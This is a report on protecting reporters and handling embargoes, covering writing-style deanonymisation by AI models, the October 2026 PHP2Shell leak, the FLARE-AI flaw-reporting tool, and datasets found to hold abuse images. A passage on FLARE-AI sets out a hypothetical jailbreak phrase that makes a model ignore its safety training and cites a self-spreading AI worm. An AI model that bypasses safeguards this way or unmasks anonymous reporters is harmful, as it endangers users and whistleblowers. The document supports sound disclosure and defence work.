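An escrow suits a pattern of behaviour by one person, when each incident is hard to prove and people are afraid to go first. A safety report is often about a single incident instead. In the invented example of the deleted safety test, only two people opened the log around the day of the report. If one of them put a complaint in escrow and the other noticed nothing, the complaint would never be matched, and people would keep using release 3.2.

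The committee also doesn't need a second witness in that case, because it can look at the log or rerun the test. Waiting for corroboration makes sense when the main question is whom to believe, but here it only delays a check that could take an afternoon.

Encryption makes the delay more dangerous because nobody can read an entry before it matches and notice that it describes an emergency. Before someone writes anything in an escrow, the reporting form should ask whether a person is in danger or an unsafe release is already in use. If so, it should send the reporter to a handler who will read the report immediately. The reporter gives up some protection, but the handler can still keep their name confidential.

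Ayres and Unkovic describe an escrow agent who forwards information under conditions fixed in advance, and a second report is only one possible condition. An employee who fears that a company will skip a promised test could ask the agent to forward a report if the model ships without that test. Someone would have to watch for the model's release, and the report could still identify the employee if no one else could have known about the skipped test.

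### Writing style as a leak

Neither a randomised "yes" nor the phone number that Callisto uses for matching reveals the reporter's writing style. But most reports contain several paragraphs in the reporter's own words, which can be enough to identify a reporter who also posts in public under their real name.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Claude Opus 4.7, then a new AI model from Anthropic, to guess the author of some of her unpublished writing. Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, wrote that it recognised her even from work she wrote in high school and in genres she had never published in. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150-word snippets were enough, and the model was right each time. Many misconduct reports are longer than that. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage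 from his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book during training.

These were informal tests by people with a lot of published writing. Mills counters in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the danger is mostly limited to such people. Semafor also reported that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. But in *claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), who describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities, repeated the experiment and was identified too. Many open-source maintainers and AI safety researchers have blogs or years of forum posts, so they are probably closer to Stevens than to someone with no public writing.

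Larger studies give success rates, though mostly for identifying people from what they reveal about themselves rather than from how they write. Lermen and colleagues, whose agent named two-thirds of a group of Hacker News users, also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. Their system found 45% of the accounts when set so that 99% of its matches were correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

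Their test on interviews is closer to a confidential report. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of scientists discussing their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 transcripts that discussed the scientists' past research. It identified nine scientists correctly, named the wrong person twice and gave no answer for the other 22, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true rate is uncertain. Even so, someone who describes their own work in a safety report gives away the same kind of clue.

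Lermen and colleagues also found that identification gets easier as the number of candidates falls. With the system set to be right 90% of the time, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. A small project has far fewer candidates than that. A short report with few personal details, however, gives the system much less to match. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' film discussions across different forums, the system found only 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

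*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model measurements of a text's vocabulary, grammar and readability to use alongside its own reading of the style. The reasoning is that a model relying only on impressions of style is less precise.

These tools can also point to the wrong person. A respondent who asks an AI model to choose among 12 colleagues may get a confident guess even if the reporter is not on the list.

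Handlers can reduce the risk by never forwarding the original text. They can store it where only investigators can read it, and write a summary for the respondent in their own words. A form with specific questions and short answers also leaves less room for a personal style than an open text box. But a summary can leave out something the respondent needs. If the exact wording of a threat is in dispute, the handler has to quote the threat, but can still paraphrase the reporter's account of it.

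Reporters can hide their writing style by rewriting a report themselves or asking an AI model to do it. Using a commercial chatbot means sharing the report with another company, so a model running on their own computer is safer. Even after rewriting, what the report reveals about the reporter's knowledge may still identify them.

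## Private reports of software flaws: the PHP leak of October 2026

When someone reports a software flaw, the contents of the report usually need more protection than the reporter's name. Many open-source projects therefore practise coordinated disclosure, which means first telling the people who can fix the flaw and telling the public later, by agreement. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo.

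In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP failed publicly. PHP is a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. Researchers had found the flaws during audits with AI models, and AI then helped at least one company rediscover them from little more than a hint.

### How a private report becomes a public fix

Many projects take reports through GitHub's private vulnerability reporting. The reporter fills in a form on the project's page, and GitHub opens a draft advisory that only the reporter, the maintainers and people they invite can read. They can discuss the flaw there and prepare a fix in a private copy of the code. The maintainers then release the fix and publish the advisory, which tells users what to update. The advisory can credit the reporter, who may decline. The maintainers see the reporter's GitHub username, so a reporter who wants to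 stay anonymous needs an account that nobody can link to them.

PHP asks reporters to use this form. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a member of the team explains that someone reads each report, tries to reproduce the problem, and checks it against a policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The team also issues its own CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, so it doesn't have to wait for GitHub, where some reviews take weeks. Daubois asks impatient reporters not to open a public issue to hurry the team.

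Most security releases are uneventful. On 30 July 2026, for example, PHP released four new versions with change notes listing the flaws they fixed. Coopersmith (2026) shared the news with a security mailing list the same day in *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases*.

Publishing a fix is riskier in open source because anyone can compare the new code with the old and find the flaw, which puts users in more danger until they update. Most PHP users also have to wait for someone else to package the fix, since the project publishes source code. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explains that a fix has to go through Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat and the makers of container images (ready-made software packages). These distributors get the patch early so that their users can update as soon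 as the flaw is public, but this means more organisations have to keep the flaw secret.

### From the first signs to a finished fix

The PHP Foundation is a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers. According to the Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team decided by consensus, few people knew that part of the code well enough, and work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure". Secrecy probably made it easier to delay the fix, since no outsider could see that it was overdue.

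On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes this as an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI models for security work. Calif soon emailed Dusch to ask for an urgent meeting and showed the team a working attack. The Foundation dates Calif's report to 11 August and says that OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. OpenAI researcher Clint Gibler puts OpenAI's discovery somewhat later, in a post quoted in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Another security firm, Wiz, reported the same root cause on 24 August.

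The fix changed 390 files, and a developer wrote the final version on 18 October, according to Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The advisory credits four finders by their GitHub usernames, two of which end in abbreviations for Wiz and OpenAI.

Meanwhile the team helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. It also gave firewall companies such as Cloudflare time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners were slow to update. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. They planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October.

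### How the secret got out

The Foundation wrote that the process worked well until two days before the planned release, but information may have started to leak earlier. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises a timeline given by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a security company that distributes container images. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day.

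The first known attempts to exploit the flaws also date from 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. It is unclear whether the people behind these attempts had heard a rumour or found a flaw themselves.

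| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | PHP's security team | Signs of one flaw, with no known way to exploit it |
| 11 to 24 August | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | The flaw and a working attack |
| By 20 October | Close to 100 vendors | Advance notice and, for distributors, the patch |
| 20 October | Anyone on security forums or social media | Both CVE numbers, then a video of an attack |
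| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Anyone who downloaded Chainguard's images | The fix in compiled form |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Everyone | The fix, its source code and the advisory |

The public leak began on the afternoon of 20 October, when a Hacker News user posted about the coming fixes. The user later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, they had wanted to warn others and had not known about any embargo. The post came down, but screenshots had already spread. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers, while acknowledging that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday.

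PHP brought the release forward by a day but couldn't release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. About half an hour after PHP announced the new date, Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack. Calif quickly deleted the video, but copies circulated. According to the Foundation, the video sped up other people's attempts to build an attack (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

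Katie Moussouris helped coordinate one of the first disclosures on this scale, for a flaw in the internet's naming system in 2008. The patches did not make the flaw obvious, and it stayed secret for 13 days after their release. In 2026, the PHP leak came before the patches. Moussouris (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell* that each extra party raises the odds of a leak and that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands", as Chainguard's overnight discovery shows.

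A leak becomes much more likely as more organisations share the secret. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then just under 10% with 10 organisations and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but even very careful organisations are unlikely to keep a secret for long if enough of them share it.

The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were, but the most widely repeated workaround protected only against the less prominent flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the workaround that PHP's advisory listed first for the more prominent one. Dusch checked several screenshots of supposed attacks and found that the attacks worked only on specially modified software. PHP could have countered the bad advice by publishing its own workarounds as soon as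 the news leaked, but a workaround also gives attackers a hint about where to look.

### Should Chainguard have waited?

Chainguard published images containing the fix more than six hours before the coordinated release. Lorenc defended the decision on the grounds that his company had found the flaw easily, much was already public, and other vendors had reported seeing exploits in use. He said that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that Chainguard made the images available to everyone. He also apologised to PHP's maintainers for the extra stress.

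Adermann replied that "there were no confirmed exploits", only people trying and failing. The Foundation objected that any attacker could now study the compiled fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Adermann said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's developers.

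Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October gives Lorenc some support, since it suggests that someone outside the group already knew or suspected something. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that attackers can exploit a flaw. Barnes argues that if probing is enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. Chainguard's decision also mainly helped users of its images and put everyone else at more risk. With the coordinated release only six hours away, waiting seems to have been the better choice.

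The vendors could have prevented much of this argument by agreeing in advance what counted as exploitation and who could end the embargo. One person at PHP could have had the final say, with a deputy to decide while that person slept. Having a clear decision-maker matters most on the last night of an embargo, when distributors in different time zones are reading the same rumours.

### What happened after the release

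Governments and companies took many sites offline while they updated. In Britain more than 30 government services went down, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities also shut down sites. The Foundation said its team had not identified a working public exploit by the time the patches came out, but attackers began trying the flaws on a large scale shortly afterwards. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful exploitation, though not on a mass scale. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass website hacks had been largely averted.

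In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. The small number of known attacks can't settle this, because it could mean either that the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared or that the patches, firewall rules and shutdowns worked. The shutdowns were costly, though, and a release without a leak would at least have given site owners correct instructions along with the alarming news.

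In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of the October fixes had been incomplete. For another flaw, PHP published a workaround on 23 October, before releasing a patch. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the fix was due in November. Dusch considered this flaw minor in comparison because an attacker could exploit it only under very particular conditions. Early publication makes more sense in a case like this, since users can protect themselves by changing one setting.

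### Too many reports, too few people

AI has also made security reports much easier to write, but somebody still has to check them. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, repeated earlier reports, or described problems that the team could not reproduce. The team closed an average of one such report a day, or about seven for every flaw it published.

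The ratio is only a rough guide to quality. Several good reports can lead to the same CVE, as happened with the flaw that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported. Some of the closed reports described real bugs that developers could fix in public. The figures also leave out the backlog. Daubois admits there is one but doesn't give its size, so outsiders can't tell whether the team is catching up.

According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a real bug. If every report took the same time, the 106 closed reports would have taken nearly 90% of the team's checking time. Someone reporting an urgent flaw then has to wait behind them, and may eventually give up and publish it.

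PHP made several changes in 2026 to cope with this. In May, the Foundation created a team to help sort reports and coordinate fixes. In July, it hired Daubois to help handle reports. In September, it temporarily added a developer, Daniel Scherzer, to work on bugs that are worth fixing but don't count as vulnerabilities. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that fixing these bugs also prevents future reports about them.

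PHP accepts reports written with AI, but the reporter must reproduce the problem, check it against the project's policy, and understand what they are sending. The team asks for the shortest script that triggers the bug and a clear account of what an attacker would gain. These rules seem better than a ban on AI, which would be hard to enforce and would turn away people who use it well. But they depend on reporters to be honest about what they have checked, and someone who sends hundreds of reports to different projects has little reason to care if one project closes their reports.

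The team also uses Daybreak Red, a restricted AI system from OpenAI, to help test whether a claimed attack works and to group reports that have the same cause. A person still makes every decision. This probably saves a lot of time, but if the reports pass through OpenAI's systems, one more company has access to unfixed flaws. A project that sends reports through an outside company's systems should tell reporters, just as a conduct committee should tell them who reads its mailbox.

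The security team now also decides by majority vote when its members disagree, after the search for consensus delayed the 2024 fix. The Foundation said its leadership would now hear much sooner about serious flaws stuck on hard trade-offs. This change takes few resources, so smaller projects could copy it, though they would find it harder to hire paid staff. Even with funding, Scherzer pushed the emergency release at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

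### Is an embargo still worth it?

If many people can find the same flaw with AI, keeping it secret protects users less than it used to, because criminals can use AI too and don't report what they find. The main PHP flaw had been in the code for more than a decade, but three organisations reported it within about two weeks, or a little longer by Gibler's account, and Chainguard then needed one night.

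This evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Calif was working in a programme that OpenAI ran, so it and OpenAI were not searching entirely independently. Chainguard already knew there was something to find in PHP, which is a large advantage. The case shows that a flaw is easy to find again once people know roughly where to look, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly someone would find it without a hint.

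If a second person privately reports the same flaw, other people may have found it without telling anyone, so the team should consider a shorter embargo. PHP's team already groups duplicate reports to save time, and it could also use them to decide how urgent a fix is.

The argument for secrecy is that users can't install a fix before it exists. If PHP had published everything on 11 August, attackers would have had ten weeks to use the flaw while developers rewrote hundreds of files. The first known attempts came on 17 October, so the embargo seems to have kept users safe for more than nine weeks. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, but publishing in August would almost certainly have caused many more.

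Extra time does not help everyone. Greig reports that one scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. An embargo can still help some of these users by giving firewall companies time to prepare.

The PHP case suggests that projects should treat the two stages of an embargo, writing the fix and distributing it, differently. Writing the fix took more than two months and needed a fairly small group, so secrecy was both valuable and possible. Distributing it involved close to 100 vendors, any of which could leak, and an attacker could have learned from the finished patch where to look. A project can take as long as it needs over the first stage if a patch is possible, which isn't true of some flaws in AI behaviour.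 It should keep the second stage as short as it can, and have the advisory and workarounds ready before it tells the wider group. But distributors need time to build and test their packages. Some hadn't finished on 20 October, and a shorter notice period would leave more of them with unfinished packages on release day.

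## Reporting flaws in AI models and datasets: FLARE-AI

Someone who finds a flaw in PHP can report it to PHP's one security team. An AI flaw can affect many organisations, because a trick that defeats one company's safety training often works on its rivals' models too, and dozens of products may run on the same model. Someone who wanted to warn everyone might have to contact a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

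FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website that turns one set of answers into a report for several organisations. A demonstration version came out on 1 July 2026, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and the research behind it in *FLARE-AI*. People can use the tool to report flaws in any general-purpose AI system, including privacy leaks and harmful advice as well as security holes.

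### What 12 existing systems offer

Before building the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for collecting reports of AI flaws and incidents.

| System | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields | Coordinates with other organisations | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes | Yes |
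| OpenAI's content form | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC, which coordinates software fixes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | No | 15 | 53 | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | No | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | 9 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
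| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 | 19 | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public list of AI controversies | No | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| OECD framework, not yet a public form | No | 7 | 29 | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 12 have a route to public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but only three accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's form covers only security vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts reports of security vulnerabilities in anyone's systems. The AI Incident Database has a much wider scope, but it mainly collects events that have already appeared in the news. Someone who wanted to report anonymously that a Google model gave dangerous medical advice had no obvious place to do so before the news had covered it.

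Many AI researchers didn't know about these channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those who did could struggle to work out what was in scope. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its reward programme. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

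### Reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted detail

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, child safety groups and similar organisations. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

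People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put reporters off, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A developer may need to know the exact version of a model, and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Some developers also asked for a link to the chat session and the reporter's country, which can affect the developer's legal duties.

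Most of these requests are reasonable, but the details also narrow down who could have filed the report. A report that gives a country, a rare product and a time might fit only a few people. A session link is worse because it leads the developer straight to an account.

The experts also disagreed about anonymity, partly because a developer can't agree on a disclosure date with someone it has no way to contact. An early version of the form required contact details, but the final version makes them optional and includes an explanation of why they help.

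Reporters can be nervous even about the wording of a heading. One heading in the form changed from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after someone pointed out that the original sounded as if the reporter were admitting to a violation.

### From three questions to a report file

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. A "yes" to the third stops the normal process. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. For example, a flaw that an attacker could use but that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability.

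The form then shows only the questions that fit the type. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The form produces a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can read it. CERT/CC can receive the report in its own format, and an incident database can take only the parts it needs.

The reporter can download the file without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security bodies and databases. The site saves time by pre-selecting those that seem relevant, but a reporter should read the list first. Every extra recipient could leak an unfixed flaw, as the PHP embargo showed, and some of the databases exist to publish what they receive. The plan is for FLARE-AI to send databases only public information and reserve the full technical details for developers, which depends on someone marking the sensitive parts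 correctly.

### How much protection does a missing name give?

FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of reports, so it has no archive for a court to demand or for hackers to steal, as they did from the crime-tip service P3. Volunteer administrators also cannot look up who reported whom.

The reporter's name is less certain to be protected. The paper's main text describes a tool with no identity requirement, but a technical appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the core required fields. The two could be compatible if the identifier is just a random number, but the sample report in the appendix contains an email address. Anyone who needs to stay anonymous should check the downloaded file before sending it.

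According to the appendix, the system will also protect identifiers with a one-way hash, a calculation that turns an email address into a code that can't be directly reversed. This protection is weaker when there are few suspects, because someone who has a dozen suspects' email addresses can run each through the same calculation and see which code matches, unless the system adds a secret value to the calculation. Longpre and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

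The planned status updates are also in some tension with confidentiality, because sending them requires someone to store a way to reach the reporter. A web server can also record a visitor's IP address, even if it never saves the report. A cautious reporter could avoid both problems by running the open-source code on their own computer and delivering the file some other way.

Once the reporter sends the file, the tool can't protect them, because each recipient has a copy and follows its own rules on storage, sharing and legal demands. A planned FLARE-AI feature would scan free text for personal information, but it may miss a distinctive writing style or a fact that only a few people know.

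The most serious risk to a reporter's anonymity comes from the evidence in the report. A good report includes the exact prompt that triggered the flaw. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer keeps logs, it can search them for that prompt and find the account used to submit it. Leaving the contact field blank then hides the reporter from everyone except the developer, the company most likely to resent the report. A reporter who wants to be anonymous to the developer has to plan for this before testing, for example by using an account with no link to their name.

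### One flaw in a model that several services host

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are easier to test in private, but their flaws are harder to fix everywhere. In a hypothetical case, a small lab publishes such a model, and three companies, A, B and C, offer it to their customers. A tester using company A's service finds a short phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training. She downloads the model and confirms the flaw on her own computer.

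She tells FLARE-AI that nobody has been harmed, that an attacker could use the flaw, and that it doesn't involve abuse material, so FLARE-AI creates a vulnerability report. She leaves out her contact details and selects the lab, services A and B, and CERT/CC, but she doesn't know that service C exists.

| Who | What they can do about the flaw | What they can learn about the tester |
|---|---|---|
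| The lab | Release a corrected version | Only what is in the file |
| Service A | Block the phrase or install the new version | Her account, if it searches its logs |
| Service B | The same as A | Only what is in the file |
| CERT/CC | Find and warn others, including service C | Only what is in the file |
| People who downloaded the model | Replace their copy, if they hear about the problem | Nothing until someone publishes the report |

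If the tester had worked only on her own computer, no company would have had a log to search. Open-weight models help people who report flaws by allowing this kind of private testing.

The tester also depends on CERT/CC to find service C. FLARE-AI can suggest the developer of a model that a report names. Tracing a flaw through every modified copy and product takes much more work, and Longpre and colleagues list it as future work.

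It is also hard to decide how long to keep this flaw secret. The AI evaluation group Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible fix, and most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category. The invented flaw is somewhere in between. The lab can fix the next version and the services can block the phrase, but copies on people's own computers stay vulnerable until their owners act, which they can't do unless they know about the flaw. A short embargo, long enough for the services to respond, seems better here than waiting for a complete fix, since there will never be one.

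Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that changed its strategy as it spread. No AI company can monitor a model running on someone else's machine, so the first warning may come from an outsider's report.

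### What was working in July 2026

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the others, it gave reporters a list of recipients and a file to download. Reporters could skip most of the duplicate form-filling but still had to contact those organisations separately.

CERT/CC is probably the most useful of the early connections. One coordinator experienced with many vendors may do more good than ten recipients who each assume that someone else is handling the problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, published the same month, FLARE-AI connects to the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software fixes. CERT/CC staff review a report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also give an AI flaw a CVE number.

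When FLARE-AI launched, nobody had measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. The evidence at launch came from the consultation, in which experts helped remove confusing questions.

More reports would not necessarily be an improvement. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026) that such schemes have to cope with large numbers of minor issues and need credible organisations behind them. PHP's security team already has this problem, and FLARE-AI could multiply it because one mistaken report could go to 12 recipients. If each spent half an hour on it, they would lose six hours in total. Security researchers in the consultation expected many near-copies of the same report and suggested finding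 them with software that compares meaning. It would also help if CERT/CC checked each report before it went to everyone else, but this would delay urgent cases.

A government database could provide the credibility Chowdhury asked for. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send the full House a bill on AI flaw reporting. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the US standards agency NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of AI flaws. The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues do, and some of FLARE-AI's developers advised on it. But it has no rules on keeping reporters' names secret and no protection from lawsuits, so it would not make reporting any safer.

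### Reports on Hugging Face are public

Many open-weight models and datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish them. Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the company's documentation as of September 2026, explains that reporting a repository (the page that holds a model or dataset) opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the company's moderators instead, so they are more private than reports about dangerous models.

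Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* justifies public reports of AI flaws with the old open-source idea that problems are easier to solve when many people can see them. This works for a wrong licence or a biased dataset, because the owner can answer in public and other users can add what they know.

Public reporting works badly when the reporter fears the owner or when the report itself is dangerous. In December 2024, the owner of a Hugging Face repository found a report headed *Ethical issue(s)* whose text had disappeared, though the reporter's username was still visible. The owner, who believed that complaints were supposed to be public, asked Hugging Face what to do. A staff member replied that the moderation team had reviewed the report and the owner could ignore it. The owner learned who had complained but not what the complaint was, nearly the reverse of what a confidential channel should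 do.

A reporter with a sensitive case should contact the company privately instead of pressing the button. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI and employs one of its lead developers, so it would make sense for the button to offer a private report as well. The site could still publish a short notice once the danger had passed.

### Datasets that are illegal to possess

A public report can do the most damage when a dataset contains images of child sexual abuse, because readers learn where to find them. A private report can also be a crime if the reporter attaches the images. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases and warn that even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Of the 12 systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's form included guidance on this material.

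LAION-5B is the best-known example. It was a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included more than 3,200 links to suspected abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside checks had confirmed. Thiel's team used software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, without viewing the images themselves. The team sent the matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm them where possible.

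LAION, the nonprofit that published the list, took it offline. It used lists from child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, and released the cleaned version in August 2024. The case shows that a report can lead to a correction without anyone in the community handling the images. But the new release could not remove images that people had already downloaded through the old links.

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity, was riskier for its users because it contained the images themselves. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that some of the pictures showed child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, these included more than 120 images of identified or known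 victims, and over 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset. Its distributor removed it after the centre's warning. According to the AI Incident Database's *NudeNet* entry, the dataset had exposed researchers to legal risk.

One of the people it harmed was Mark Russo, an app developer. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he put the dataset in his Google Drive without knowing what it contained. Google suspended his accounts and told him they held content involving the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. His report to a child safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

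Google suspended Russo's account because of the files in it, apparently before he made his report, so it doesn't seem to have punished him for reporting. A promise to keep his name secret would therefore not have helped him. He needed a quick way to show Google that he had stored a widely used research dataset by accident and was helping to get it removed. Child protection organisations could give reporters a dated confirmation, and storage companies could agree to consider it in appeals.

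Legal penalties can be harsher than those a storage company imposes. US federal law offers a defence to people who promptly destroy or report such images, but only if they had fewer than three, and someone who had downloaded NudeNet would have had far more. Researchers who have done so should stop copying the files and get legal advice before doing anything else with them.

### Where to send a report about abuse images

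A report like this should go to an organisation with authority to handle the material, such as NCMEC in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the Canadian centre. It can also go to the police. The reporter should ask how to identify the images, since a link or a file name may be enough.

Open communities need to be particularly careful with shared mailboxes. If a reporter emails an illegal image to a conduct committee with seven members, all seven may end up with a copy. The reporting page should tell people not to send such images and link to the right authority. The project can still act on a report without images, for example by taking down the dataset and telling users that a child protection organisation is examining it.

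When a reporter answers "yes" to FLARE-AI's third question, the site does not accept the report and explains where to report instead. Child safety experts had suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and a separate report, without any sensitive material, to FLARE-AI. Some would have limited this second report to fixed answers, such as the model's name and a statement that there was a risk of abuse material.

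Refusing the report is safer for a new tool, because a frightened reporter may paste in something illegal. But a developer whose model generates abuse images then won't hear about it through FLARE-AI, and may keep offering the model while the authorities work through their queue. The version with fixed answers would let FLARE-AI inform the developer at little risk, and could be added once FLARE-AI delivers reports reliably.

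### What a safe harbour covers in 2026

People who test AI models face legal risks even when the material is lawful. Many companies' terms forbid the kind of testing that finds flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from such penalties. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for both shared reporting systems and protection for researchers.

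American researchers have had some protection from prosecution since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a person who checks whether a chatbot encourages delusions may not be doing security research.

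In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work.

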